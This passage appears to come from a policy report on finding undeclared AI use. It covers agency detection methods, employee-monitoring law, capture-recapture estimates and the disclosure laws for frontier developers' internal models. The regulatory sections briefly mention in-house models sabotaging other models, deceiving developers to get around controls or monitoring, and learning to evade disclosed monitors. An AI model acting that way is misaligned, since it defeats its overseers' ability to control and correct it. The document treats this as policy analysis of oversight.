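A second source of evidence can eliminate most false alarms. Suppose the agency's first test looks for network connections to AI services, and the agency adds a second test, with the same error rates, that searches the applications' code. If the two tests err independently, they will both flag 81 of the 100 applications that use AI, but only about two of the 4,900 that don't.

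| Rule for raising an alert | AI applications found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags it | 90 | 98 | 48% |
| Both tests flag it | 81 | 2 | 98% |
| At least one of the two flags it | 99 | 194 | 34% |

Requiring a positive result from both tests removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses 19 real uses, compared with ten for a single test. The agency can immediately request inventory entries for the 83 applications that both tests flagged and put the other 210 in a queue. About 18 of those 210, or one in twelve, use AI, so it would make sense to start with the applications that affect people's rights or safety.

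The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Two products that use the same catalogue will probably mislabel the same website, so their agreement adds very little. Domain lookups and proxy logs have a similar weakness. Both record the same visit, so a news page with a chatbot widget could produce a false match in both. A network log and a code search are a better pair, although both can miss an application that runs entirely on a supplier's computers.

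Government agencies can realistically expect about half of their alerts to be correct. In July 2023 the IRS filtered a spreadsheet of 356 data projects for those that their owners had labelled as AI, and got 33. TIGTA concluded that 16 of the 33 were not AI projects, which means 52 percent were correct, and found two AI projects that the filter had missed. The IRS was searching owners' labels rather than technical traces, but as with technical alerts, someone had to contact the project owners to find out what the systems did.

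### Limits on monitoring staff

Searching for software and monitoring people are legally different activities, although the same log can be used for both. In *Asset management*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), itself suggests asset discovery tools and physical checks of equipment. A list of the programs on a shared server raises few privacy questions, but a log that links a named employee to every website she visited is personal data. The text she typed into a chatbot may include details of her health, finances or opinion of her manager.

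In the UK and the European Union, data protection law requires an employer to have a lawful reason for monitoring, to collect no more than it needs and, with narrow exceptions, to tell staff. The employer must also assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to intrude seriously on people's privacy. Consent is usually a weak legal basis because employees may not feel free to refuse.

A ban on personal use doesn't remove these duties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer banned private use of its computers and then read an employee's personal messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. An employer that bans chatbots and then reads employees' prompts without warning could face the same objection.

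Labour law can also require companies to negotiate. In Germany, a company with a works council (elected staff representatives) needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have interpreted this requirement broadly, so it could well cover a cloud access broker that lists AI use by employee name.

US law generally gives employers more freedom on their own equipment. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of messages on an officer's work pager. The department had a work-related reason, looked at only two months of messages and left out those he had sent off duty. A public agency that collected every prompt indefinitely would have a weaker case. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Federal labour law restricts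 private employers' spying on union organising, which an employee might discuss with a chatbot.

A search for undeclared AI can stay well within these limits because an inventory doesn't need employees' names. The team can begin with totals for each product and department, such as 340 visits to one chatbot from the benefits office in March. That is enough to approach the office's manager. Totals offer less protection in an office of three people, so the team may need to combine small offices before sharing the figures.

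The team should also decide in advance how long it will keep the detailed logs, who can search them and whether managers may use them for discipline. NCSC advises against blaming staff for shadow IT, because blame makes their colleagues less willing to mention their own. It also recommends preventing bulk searches of asset records, because a complete list of an organisation's systems would be valuable to an attacker.

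Completing an inventory rarely requires reading prompts. If the benefits office's visits to chatbot sites suggest that someone may be using a chatbot to decide claims, the agency has a strong reason to investigate, since that would be a high-impact use. Even then, asking caseworkers how they reach their decisions is less intrusive than reading their prompts, and it may also identify anyone using a chatbot to decide claims on a phone.

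## Matching an inventory against other records and estimating what is still missing

A search of networks and devices will usually miss AI that runs on a contractor's computers, but there will be a contract and there may be a privacy assessment. Reconciliation means comparing these records with the inventory, entry by entry, to see what each one lacks. The number of matches also gives a rough estimate of how many deployments are missing from both the records and the inventory.

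### Choosing the records

The best records to compare with an inventory are those made for another purpose. For example, payments to a supplier can reveal an AI system even if the unit using it ignored the request to report its AI use cases. The auditor should ask how each record was made, because a list that a privacy office copied from the inventory will match it even where the inventory is wrong.

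| Record | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and card purchases | The supplier, the product and the office that paid | Free tools, and AI inside a larger service |
| Security authorisations | Systems that officials approved | Systems that nobody submitted for approval |
| Privacy assessments | A system's purpose and the personal data it uses | AI that handles no personal data |
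| Budget requests | Planned projects and who will pay for them | Small projects, and AI within general IT costs |
| Job descriptions | Teams that build or run models | AI work by staff with other job titles |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Internal lists, emails and contracts | Exempt documents, and those nobody requested |

No single record is enough to check an inventory. The Department of Agriculture's security database, for example, lacked most of the AI that the department had declared. The Interior Department's bureaus had no dedicated AI staff and gave the work to project managers, biologists and others, according to the department's Office of Inspector General, so job titles would have been little help there.

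Outsiders can obtain some of these records through freedom-of-information requests. The US law covers existing documents, so an agency does not have to write a new list of the AI it uses. Asking for specific records, such as every privacy assessment since 2024 that mentions machine learning, is more likely to succeed. Agencies can withhold exempt material and may take months to reply. The advocacy groups that obtained ICE's internal AI records had to sue for them.

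Some of these laws also require agencies to publish information without waiting for a request. Australian agencies, for example, must publish details of their decision-making powers. In October 2025 the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting*. iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* reports that only four disclosed automated decision-making through the official publication scheme. Some of the other 19 may not have used their authority, but an auditor would know to ask them whether they had.

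### From leads to findings

Suppose an agency's inventory lists 40 AI systems. An auditor searches the contracts, security authorisations and privacy assessments without looking at the inventory first, and finds 50 leads.

The auditor can compare the two lists only if both use the same unit, because one contract may cover three uses, and three offices may have bought the same product separately. A practical unit is one product that one office uses for one purpose, which this example calls a system. The auditor splits or merges entries on both lists until each line describes one system.

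Next, the auditor checks whether each lead matches an inventory entry on the office, the purpose and the supplier or product. Names alone are unreliable, because a contract may use the vendor's name for a tool while the inventory uses a nickname. In this example, 18 leads match an inventory entry and 32 do not.

The auditor then interviews the owners of the 32 systems. The auditor can ask whether each system is running, what it does, whether it contains AI and whether the owner thinks an existing entry covers it. If the owner claims an exemption, the auditor should ask which rule applies and write down the answer.

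| Result | Leads | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the inventory | 18 | Check that the entry is accurate |
| Undeclared | 12 | Ask the office for an entry |
| Exempt | 4 | Record the rule that applies |
| Duplicate of another lead | 9 | Merge the two |
| Not AI | 7 | Remove it and note why |

The search therefore found 30 systems that belong in the inventory, 18 of which were already there. The auditor should also ask about the 22 inventory entries that the search did not find, since some might be retired or might not be AI. In this example, all 22 turn out to be AI systems still in use.

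Real lists are much harder to match. Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, surveyed state bodies and local councils in New South Wales, Australia, about automated decision-making, which includes AI and simpler software. They also searched official websites, annual reports and procurement records for terms such as "algorithm" and "machine learning." They found 213 systems through the survey and 530 likely ones through the document search, but could match only 12 to 18 percent of the surveyed systems to anything in the documents.

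Part of the problem was that agencies tended to write about "digital" services or "online registration", while the researchers were searching for automation. The documents also went back years and described plans that agencies may have abandoned. Procurement records produced only 31 possible systems, of which 10 looked relevant. One lead was a 2017 invitation to tender for a mobile number-plate reader that nobody had declared in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether the agency had failed to report it, stopped using it or never bought it, but an interview can settle that kind of question.

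The NSW Ombudsman, which had commissioned the research, then tried a simpler method. It sent every department the answers from its own agencies and asked what was missing, according to *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024). The number of state systems rose from 136 to 198. The office did not send councils a second request, and their total stayed at 77. Some of the increase came from departments that had ignored the first survey, so the draft list does not explain all of it. But showing people a list and asking them to correct it takes little effort, and it was especially worthwhile here because few departments had a unit that knew about all their systems.

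### Spending records that could not identify AI

The Interior Department's inspector general tried to find out how much the department had spent on AI in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, but could not because the department had merged AI costs with other IT costs.

The inspectors asked the bureaus directly about AI funding, but the answers could not be combined into a total. The Bureau of Reclamation reported $3.1 million for research projects. The Bureau of Trust Funds Administration reported $1.5 million for software that includes an AI text-recognition feature, so that figure also covers the software's other functions. The Geological Survey, which began developing machine-learning models in the 1980s, had no amounts available. Eight bureaus and offices said they had no dedicated funds for AI projects.

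An auditor could easily misread that last answer as "no AI," when bureaus were paying for AI out of their ordinary programme budgets and the department's inventory listed 180 uses. A missing budget line is therefore very weak evidence that a bureau has no AI to declare.

Interior's purchasing records didn't even reliably identify IT, so they can't be relied on to identify AI. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Did Not Always Appropriately Classify* (2025) examined 167 purchases that staff had labelled as "other" services and concluded that 98 of them, worth nearly $40 million, were IT. Staff had to choose from 9,456 product codes, only 662 of which sent a request to an IT official for approval. Even the chief information officer's office, which is supposed to track IT spending, had mislabelled all ten of its purchases in the sample.

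The inspectors' search method is still worth copying. They looked for IT terms in each purchase description and checked whether the vendor belonged to an IT industry. They rated the likelihood that a purchase was IT as high if both signs were present and medium if only one was. They then read the statements of work for a selection of purchases. An AI auditor could do the same with AI terms and a list of AI vendors, but should expect disagreement about what counts as AI. Some bureau staff insisted to the inspectors that web subscriptions offering management advice were not IT, and the chief information officer's office overruled them.

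The sample's 59 percent error rate can't be generalized to the rest of Interior's purchases, because the inspectors chose purchases by judgment and favoured suspicious ones. Almost a third of the sample came from the "high" group, which made up less than 2 percent of the 8,764 requests with those labels. The purchasing system may also lack small purchases, because staff don't have to use it for purchases of $10,000 or less. An auditor looking for chatbot subscriptions would also need the card statements.

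Interior has since added three software bots, named Bob, Bobby and Oz, partly to prevent this kind of mislabelling, according to GovWin IQ's *What Interior's Newest AI Tools Mean for Federal Contractors* (2026).

### Estimating the total from the overlap

In the invented example, the auditor has now seen 52 systems: 22 only in the inventory, 12 only in the search, and 18 in both. Capture-recapture is a way of estimating how many are in neither. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If 60 percent of the second catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 60 percent of the fish in the lake.

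The inventory is the first sample and the search is the second. Of the 30 systems the search found, 18, or 60 percent, were in the inventory. If the search was equally likely to find listed and unlisted systems, the inventory contains about 60 percent of all the agency's systems. It lists 40, so the total is about 40 ÷ 0.6, or 67.

The Chapman estimator is a version of this calculation that works better with small numbers:

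N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

N is the estimated total number of systems, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of systems on both. If the inventory lists 40 systems, the other list has 30, and 18 are on both, then N is 41 × 31 ÷ 19 − 1, or about 66. The auditor has seen 52 different systems across the two lists, so an estimated 14 are on neither. The inventory covers 40 of the estimated 66, or about 61 percent.

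The usual formula for the estimate's variance is (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)). This gives about 46, so the standard error is about 6.8. Going about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a rough 95 percent range of 53 to 79 systems, so coverage could be from about 51 to 75 percent. The range accounts only for chance in which systems appear on both lists, and the true total can lie well outside it if the method's assumptions are wrong.

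Estimating the total number of systems from two lists requires knowing how many entries they share as well as how long each list is. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), a paper on quality control, lists the counts required: items that only the first inspector found, items that only the second found, and items that both found. Lists of 40 and 30 systems with 29 in common would imply a total of about 41, whereas the same lists with five in common would imply about 211. Canada's official register and the researchers' list therefore can't give an estimate of the total until someone matches their entries. The overlap is also useless if one list came from the other. If ICE drew its 23 public entries from its internal list of about 42, the formula would only return the length of the internal list.

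Published estimates of this kind for AI inventories are hard to find. The closest comparison may be a US government register of deaths during arrest, which also depended on voluntary reports from the agencies involved. In *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program*, Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015) compared the register's 3,620 killings by police with 3,385 on an FBI list. They estimated that police had killed at least 7,427 people over the eight years studied, so the register had captured about half of the killings, and more than a quarter were on neither list.

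The register became more complete when its staff stopped waiting for reports and began searching the web for cases, which they sent to state officials to verify. By 2011 it was capturing an estimated 69 percent of cases. An AI inventory office could similarly search contracts and news stories for missing deployments and ask officials to verify them.

### Why the estimate can be wrong

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict and gives four conditions for the basic method. The population must not change between the two lists, every member must be equally likely to appear, the lists must be independent, and there must be no matching errors. An AI inventory is unlikely to meet all four conditions.

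The most likely problem is that well-known systems appear on both lists. Suppose the agency really has 125 systems, 25 well known and 100 obscure. The inventory and the search each include 20 of the well-known systems, with 16 in common. The inventory also lists 20 of the obscure systems and the search finds 10, with 2 in common. That makes 40 declared, 30 found and 18 on both, as before. The formula still gives 66, but the true total is almost twice that.

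In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) argued that the estimate of US police killings was too low because a killing on one list was more likely to appear on the other. In 26 states, officials had relied solely on the media to identify cases for the register, and a killing that attracts reporters is also more likely to reach the FBI's list. Lum and Ball measured how strongly lists of killings had overlapped in five other countries and applied those measurements to the US data. The estimated total rose to about 10,000, which would mean that the register had captured little more than a third. Their correction assumes that the American lists overlapped about as strongly as the foreign ones, but their case that the earlier estimate was too low is convincing.

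An auditor can reduce this bias by dividing the systems into groups and estimating each group separately, as *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recommends. In the invented example, this gives about 25 well-known systems and 76 obscure ones. The total of 101 is much closer to 125, though the estimate for obscure systems depends on only two matches. Grouping doesn't always help. In the police data it added only 137 deaths to the estimate, perhaps because the groups didn't capture what makes a killing visible.

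The estimate can also be too high. If the inventory contains mostly purchased tools and the auditor searches mostly in-house code, the lists will overlap little even if both are fairly complete. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier experiment that extracted citations automatically in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21 percent of the citations found by label were also found by name. Writers usually need only one of the two, which tends to push the estimate up. Differences in how easy the citations were to find tend to push it down, and the experiment had no true count to check the estimate against.

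A few matching mistakes can change the estimate substantially when the lists are this short. If the auditor fails to recognise three true matches, the estimate in the main example rises from 66 to 78. Three false matches would instead lower it from 66 to 57. Counting systems that aren't AI also distorts the estimate. If five of the auditor's 12 unmatched finds were ordinary software, removing them would lower the estimate from 66 to 55.

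No formula can count systems that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as a chatbot that someone uses only on a personal phone. The police study had a similar gap because some law enforcement agencies reported to neither list. Banks and colleagues reached their figure of 7,427 by assuming that these agencies had no deaths. When they instead assumed that the agencies resembled those that did report, the total rose by a third, to 9,937.

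The New South Wales lists meet almost none of the conditions. The formula would give a total of between 2,900 and 4,200 systems, but that estimate is not credible. The document search included old, abandoned and out-of-scope projects that could not have matched anything in the survey, and Weatherall and colleagues warn that the two datasets are not comparable. An auditor should therefore finish the interviews and remove such entries before making an estimate.

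### Adding a third list or a random sample

Two lists give three counts, which aren't enough to estimate both the total and how strongly the lists are linked. A third list raises the number of counts to seven and lets the auditor check the link directly.

Suppose the auditor had left the privacy assessments out of the original search and now uses them as a separate list of 20 AI systems. The inventory contains 14 of them and the search found ten. If the inventory and the search were unrelated, about seven of the 20 should be on both (14 × 10 ÷ 20). If the auditor finds nine, well-known systems are probably appearing on both lists and the estimate of 66 is probably too low, although with only 20 systems this could be chance. The third list is still useful because five of its systems are on neither of the others.

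Adding more lists doesn't remove every assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that the usual model must still assume no further link involving all the lists at once, and that some kinds of dependence make the total impossible to determine. Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after a review, and they find that it needs many reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four reviewers.

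A random sample of offices is usually the better choice for an agency, since the agency can order its offices to cooperate. The auditor picks offices by lottery and inspects each one thoroughly, using contracts, device records and interviews. Obscure systems then have the same chance of selection as famous ones. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the two-list method is valid by design when the second list is drawn at random, without regard to the first.

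*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after voluntary disease testing has closed, so that the sample doesn't affect who volunteers. Likewise, an office that expects an audit may declare more AI than it otherwise would, which would make the inventory look more complete than it is in other offices.

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) estimates the total by dividing the number of new cases found in a sample by the fraction sampled, then adding the cases already on the list. If an agency with 40 declared systems inspects 25 of its 100 offices and finds six undeclared systems, it should expect about 24 undeclared systems (6 ÷ 0.25) across all its offices, for an estimated total of 64.

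Because six is a small number, the 95 percent range is wide, at roughly 47 to 81, and it would be wider if undeclared systems cluster in a few offices. The auditor must also find everything in the offices chosen by lottery, and even a thorough inspection can miss a chatbot on someone's phone.

### When the search may stop

In *Crowdtesting* (2018), a round of software testing ends when the estimated number of bugs equals the number already found. By that rule, the auditor who has found 52 systems and estimates a total of 66 should keep looking. But if well-known systems dominate both lists, the estimate will be too low and the auditor will stop searching too soon.

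The rule also treats every missing system alike, although an undeclared tool that helps decide who gets a benefit matters far more than an undeclared meeting transcriber. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) argues that the decision to release software should depend on how likely users are to encounter an undiscovered defect, regardless of how many defects remain. For an AI inventory, the equivalent is the chance that an undeclared system will affect someone's rights or safety.

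A sensible rule would therefore be stricter for high-impact uses. The auditor would first resolve every mismatch that might involve one, then inspect a new random sample of offices. If the sample contains no undeclared high-impact use, the search for those uses may stop. The search for other uses may stop when estimated coverage reaches a level the agency chose beforehand, such as 90 percent.

A clean result is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If an auditor inspects 25 of 100 offices, chosen at random, and finds no undeclared high-impact use, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than ten of the 100 have one. An agency that wants stronger evidence should inspect more offices. It should choose the number in advance, because an auditor who keeps drawing small samples will eventually get a clean one by luck. If the sample does contain an undeclared high-impact use,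 the auditor should look for the same product in every other office before drawing a new sample.

The result also goes out of date. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate of the security flaws left in a program may have little value if programmers are changing the code quickly. An agency's AI changes with every new contract and software update, so the agency should draw a new sample at least as often as it compiles the inventory.

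## What AI developers must tell regulators about internally used models

A company that develops a model and uses it only in-house signs no contract for an auditor to find, and the technical traces stay on its own computers. Outsiders therefore learn about the model mainly from the company, so the law's disclosure requirements matter a great deal.

When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists produce evidence about it through complaints, tests and news stories. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model available only to its developer's staff generates none of this evidence. Regulators in some other dangerous industries collect information before a product reaches the market. US nuclear inspectors work on site at plants, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

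The in-house version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model run code on company servers or start training runs. Mistakes or sabotage by such a model could carry over into the models it helps to build.

### What the laws require

Three US states have passed very similar laws covering "frontier models," meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties on internal use apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

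California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains two main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, escaping its developer's or user's control, or helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

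SB 53 does not require developers to list their internal models or describe what each one does. A company could probably run a dozen of them, send the state a summary that names none, and still comply. The state would not know about those models, but they would not count as undeclared, because no rule required the company to list them.

The public sees even less than the state does. Legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

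New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text, so older descriptions of the law are unreliable. The current version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, largely copies California's duties on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The registration form covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not its models. The office can write further reporting rules, though, so it could perhaps ask for a list of internal models without a new law.

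Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, the Daily Herald reports. The act requires the same quarterly summaries. It gives no separate start date for them, which suggests that developers must provide them from January 2027, when the law takes effect. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year.

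The European Union's AI Act deals with internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper argue that a model can count as on the market without being sold. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use," and an explanatory recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Connecting an internal model to the company's code and servers would probably count as building it into a system. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But models posing "systemic risk," a category meant for the most capable ones, should always be covered. The Act might not cover a model that a company uses only outside the EU.

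Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give regulators a detailed report on each model they place on the market. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this report must describe how the developer uses the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their argument that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, because the developer would then have to submit the detailed report too.

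| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Internal use of a frontier model by a large developer | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Placing a model on the market, which may include internal use |
| Content of the report | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same | Safety framework, plus a detailed report for models on the market |
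| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | When the model or its risks change materially |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks | None in the Act | Employees who handle critical safety risks | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
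| Outside check on the report | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Regulators may request more documents |

The incident deadlines apply to internal models too, and all three states shorten them to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most incidents the state laws define involve actual harm. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. No deadline starts until the developer notices the deception.

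California and Illinois protect employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses the model and sees something alarming would have to rely on general whistleblower law. California's legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. The EU directive covers contractors as well as employees.

### What the Illinois audit will check

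Officials in California and New York must review the incident reports that developers send them, but neither state's law requires anyone to review the quarterly summaries. Both laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though a regulator with only a summary would struggle to spot one.

Illinois goes further. Its auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. They can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result, but it can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

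Developers may have trouble finding suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

The audit covers only the section of the Act on the safety framework, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. It doesn't cover the sections on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An auditor could therefore check whether a summary matches the assessment behind it, but the Act doesn't expressly require a search for internal models that the company never assessed. A good auditor might still look for them, because the audit report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.

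### Testing the three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the regulation of internal models: unclear scope, assessments made at a fixed point in time, and information that only the company holds. They published their analysis in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law.

Kwon and Casper's main example of unclear scope is the word "extensively." All three state laws require a developer's framework to explain how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally," but none defines the phrase. A company could give a model to 50 researchers for months and claim this was still a trial. The problem is real but smaller than they suggest, because the word doesn't appear in the duty to send summaries. That duty covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. A company that does fewer assessments will have less to summarise,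 although it must still follow its own framework.

The internal-use duties of all three states also do not apply to models below the computing threshold, however capable those models are. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial AI development wouldn't qualify, but they acknowledge that the exemption's boundaries are untested.

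The second gap is that a developer can make major changes to an internal model without having to report them before the next summary. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do things the assessment didn't cover. The state laws require frameworks to explain when a modified model needs new disclosures, but those disclosures are the public reports that accompany a release, so they don't apply if the model stays in-house. In California, the next summary could be more than three months away, because the developer may set another reasonable schedule.

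The EU Code handles this better on paper, because signatories must update a model report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example when it gains access to more tools. But the company decides what is material, and it could treat each of 20 small changes as immaterial even if together they are material.

The third gap is the most serious for finding undeclared models. A regulator usually needs to know that a model exists before it can ask about it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a federal bill from September 2025 that would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The department would first have to know which company to ask, and it might never notice a company that has only internal models.

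Registration in New York and Illinois partly solves this problem because regulators learn which companies to ask, though not which models to ask about. The Illinois audit should also help, because it will let an outsider compare a company's statements with its records.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives the model access to sensitive systems. Those duties would cover a model the company still calls experimental, but regulators would depend on the company to describe its use accurately. A threshold for the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless model that many people use and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

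### When a model counts as internally deployed

Researchers don't agree on what an internally deployed model is. Kwon and Casper use the term for systems available "exclusively within the developing organization." Charnock and colleagues reject this definition because it leaves out public models that also do sensitive work in-house. Their definition covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks," which shape its own AI research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data and testing other models.

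Suppose a company's engineers use a new model to write training code from March to June. It counts under both definitions. In July the company releases the model to customers, and the engineers keep using it in the same way. The model no longer counts under Kwon and Casper's definition, but it still counts under Charnock and colleagues'. If the company keeps a separate helpful-only version in-house, that version counts under both.

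| Invented model | Kwon and Casper | Charnock and colleagues | Internal use under the state laws, if the model and developer are large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public model that also writes training code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased model that only studies how customers behave | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public chatbot that the sales team uses for emails | No | No | Yes |

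The state laws cover the most because they refer to the internal use of frontier models, regardless of public access or task. Of the two research definitions, Charnock and colleagues' is more useful for an inventory, because releasing a model doesn't make its in-house work safer. But it would miss the use of a powerful unreleased model to analyse detailed personal data about a company's users, which is one of the uses that worry Kwon and Casper most. Such cases may be rare, since Charnock and colleagues expect most unreleased models to do some privileged work.

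### What developers could disclose

The laws give little detail about what a report on internal use should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of questions that a developer could answer publicly or in a confidential report.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main objection | Proposed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on AI research tests, and their share of the computing power used to run models | Rivals could learn its strategy | Tell regulators first and publish after a delay |
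| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Rivals could copy its methods | Publish a general description and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | How it monitors the models, and whether it has tested ways around the monitoring | Attackers, or the models themselves, could learn to evade it | Redact the public version and send the rest securely |
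| Governance | Which uses it bans, who has access, and how it handles problems | The answers could expose poor practices | Let outsiders review them in confidence |

A company that finds it too burdensome to report all this could start with four items: the behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, the differences between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This would close much of the timing gap, although the company would still decide which changes are significant.

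The proposal wouldn't produce a public inventory. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any one time and how long each has been running, but gave those questions a lower priority. That is reasonable, since a count alone reveals little about risk. But even a rough count would be valuable for finding undeclared models, because an auditor could compare it with the company's records.

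Confidential reporting is a good way to address concerns about trade secrets. Regulators already handle sensitive information about banks, nuclear plants and drugs. OpenAI has also published a general account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Security concerns are harder to address, because a report that describes every safeguard would be worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues suggest encrypted transfers and separate treatment for information about how a company trains its models to behave well, which seldom reveals a specific weakness.

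Disclosure could also intensify competition. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish such figures only in summary form, or give them only to regulators and to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. This should help, but the public would then know least about the shift in computing power that most affects the pace of AI development.

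Charnock and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost, but they expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company has to draw up and reconcile a list of its internal models. Running difficult tests on every model would also be expensive, so they would require new scores only after major updates or every 90 days. Large developers already run many of these tests before a release. The initial cost is also partly an argument for the proposal, since a company without such a list can't be sure its reports are complete.

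Verification is the hardest problem. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead because its published framework creates a written record. That argument is weak because a record deters false statements only if someone might later discover the truth, and a framework describes a company's procedures, not the models it is running. Outside access is a better safeguard. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation group METR examine their most capable internal models, but they did so voluntarily.

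### Federal review and the state laws

The federal government has relied on voluntary oversight too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review process for new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A developer can therefore decline to let officials examine an internal model.

Binding federal rules could replace some of the state duties. In California and New York, a developer could follow a state-approved federal standard for reporting incidents, but would still have to send the state its summaries on internal use.

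Illinois would let developers follow an approved federal standard in place of its whole Act, to the extent that they meet the standard. The standard would have to include comparable incident reporting and outside audits, but the Act doesn't expressly require it to include regular reports on internal use. If Illinois approved a standard without those reports, it might stop receiving quarterly summaries.

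## How an AI developer can keep account of its internal models

A developer can report only the internal models it knows about, and a large developer may not know about all of them. Its researchers copy, modify and run models every day, often for temporary work. But large models need expensive chips that the developer owns or rents, so it can compare what staff say they ran with how much the chips were used. An agency looking for chatbots usually can't make this check.

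### Risks before release

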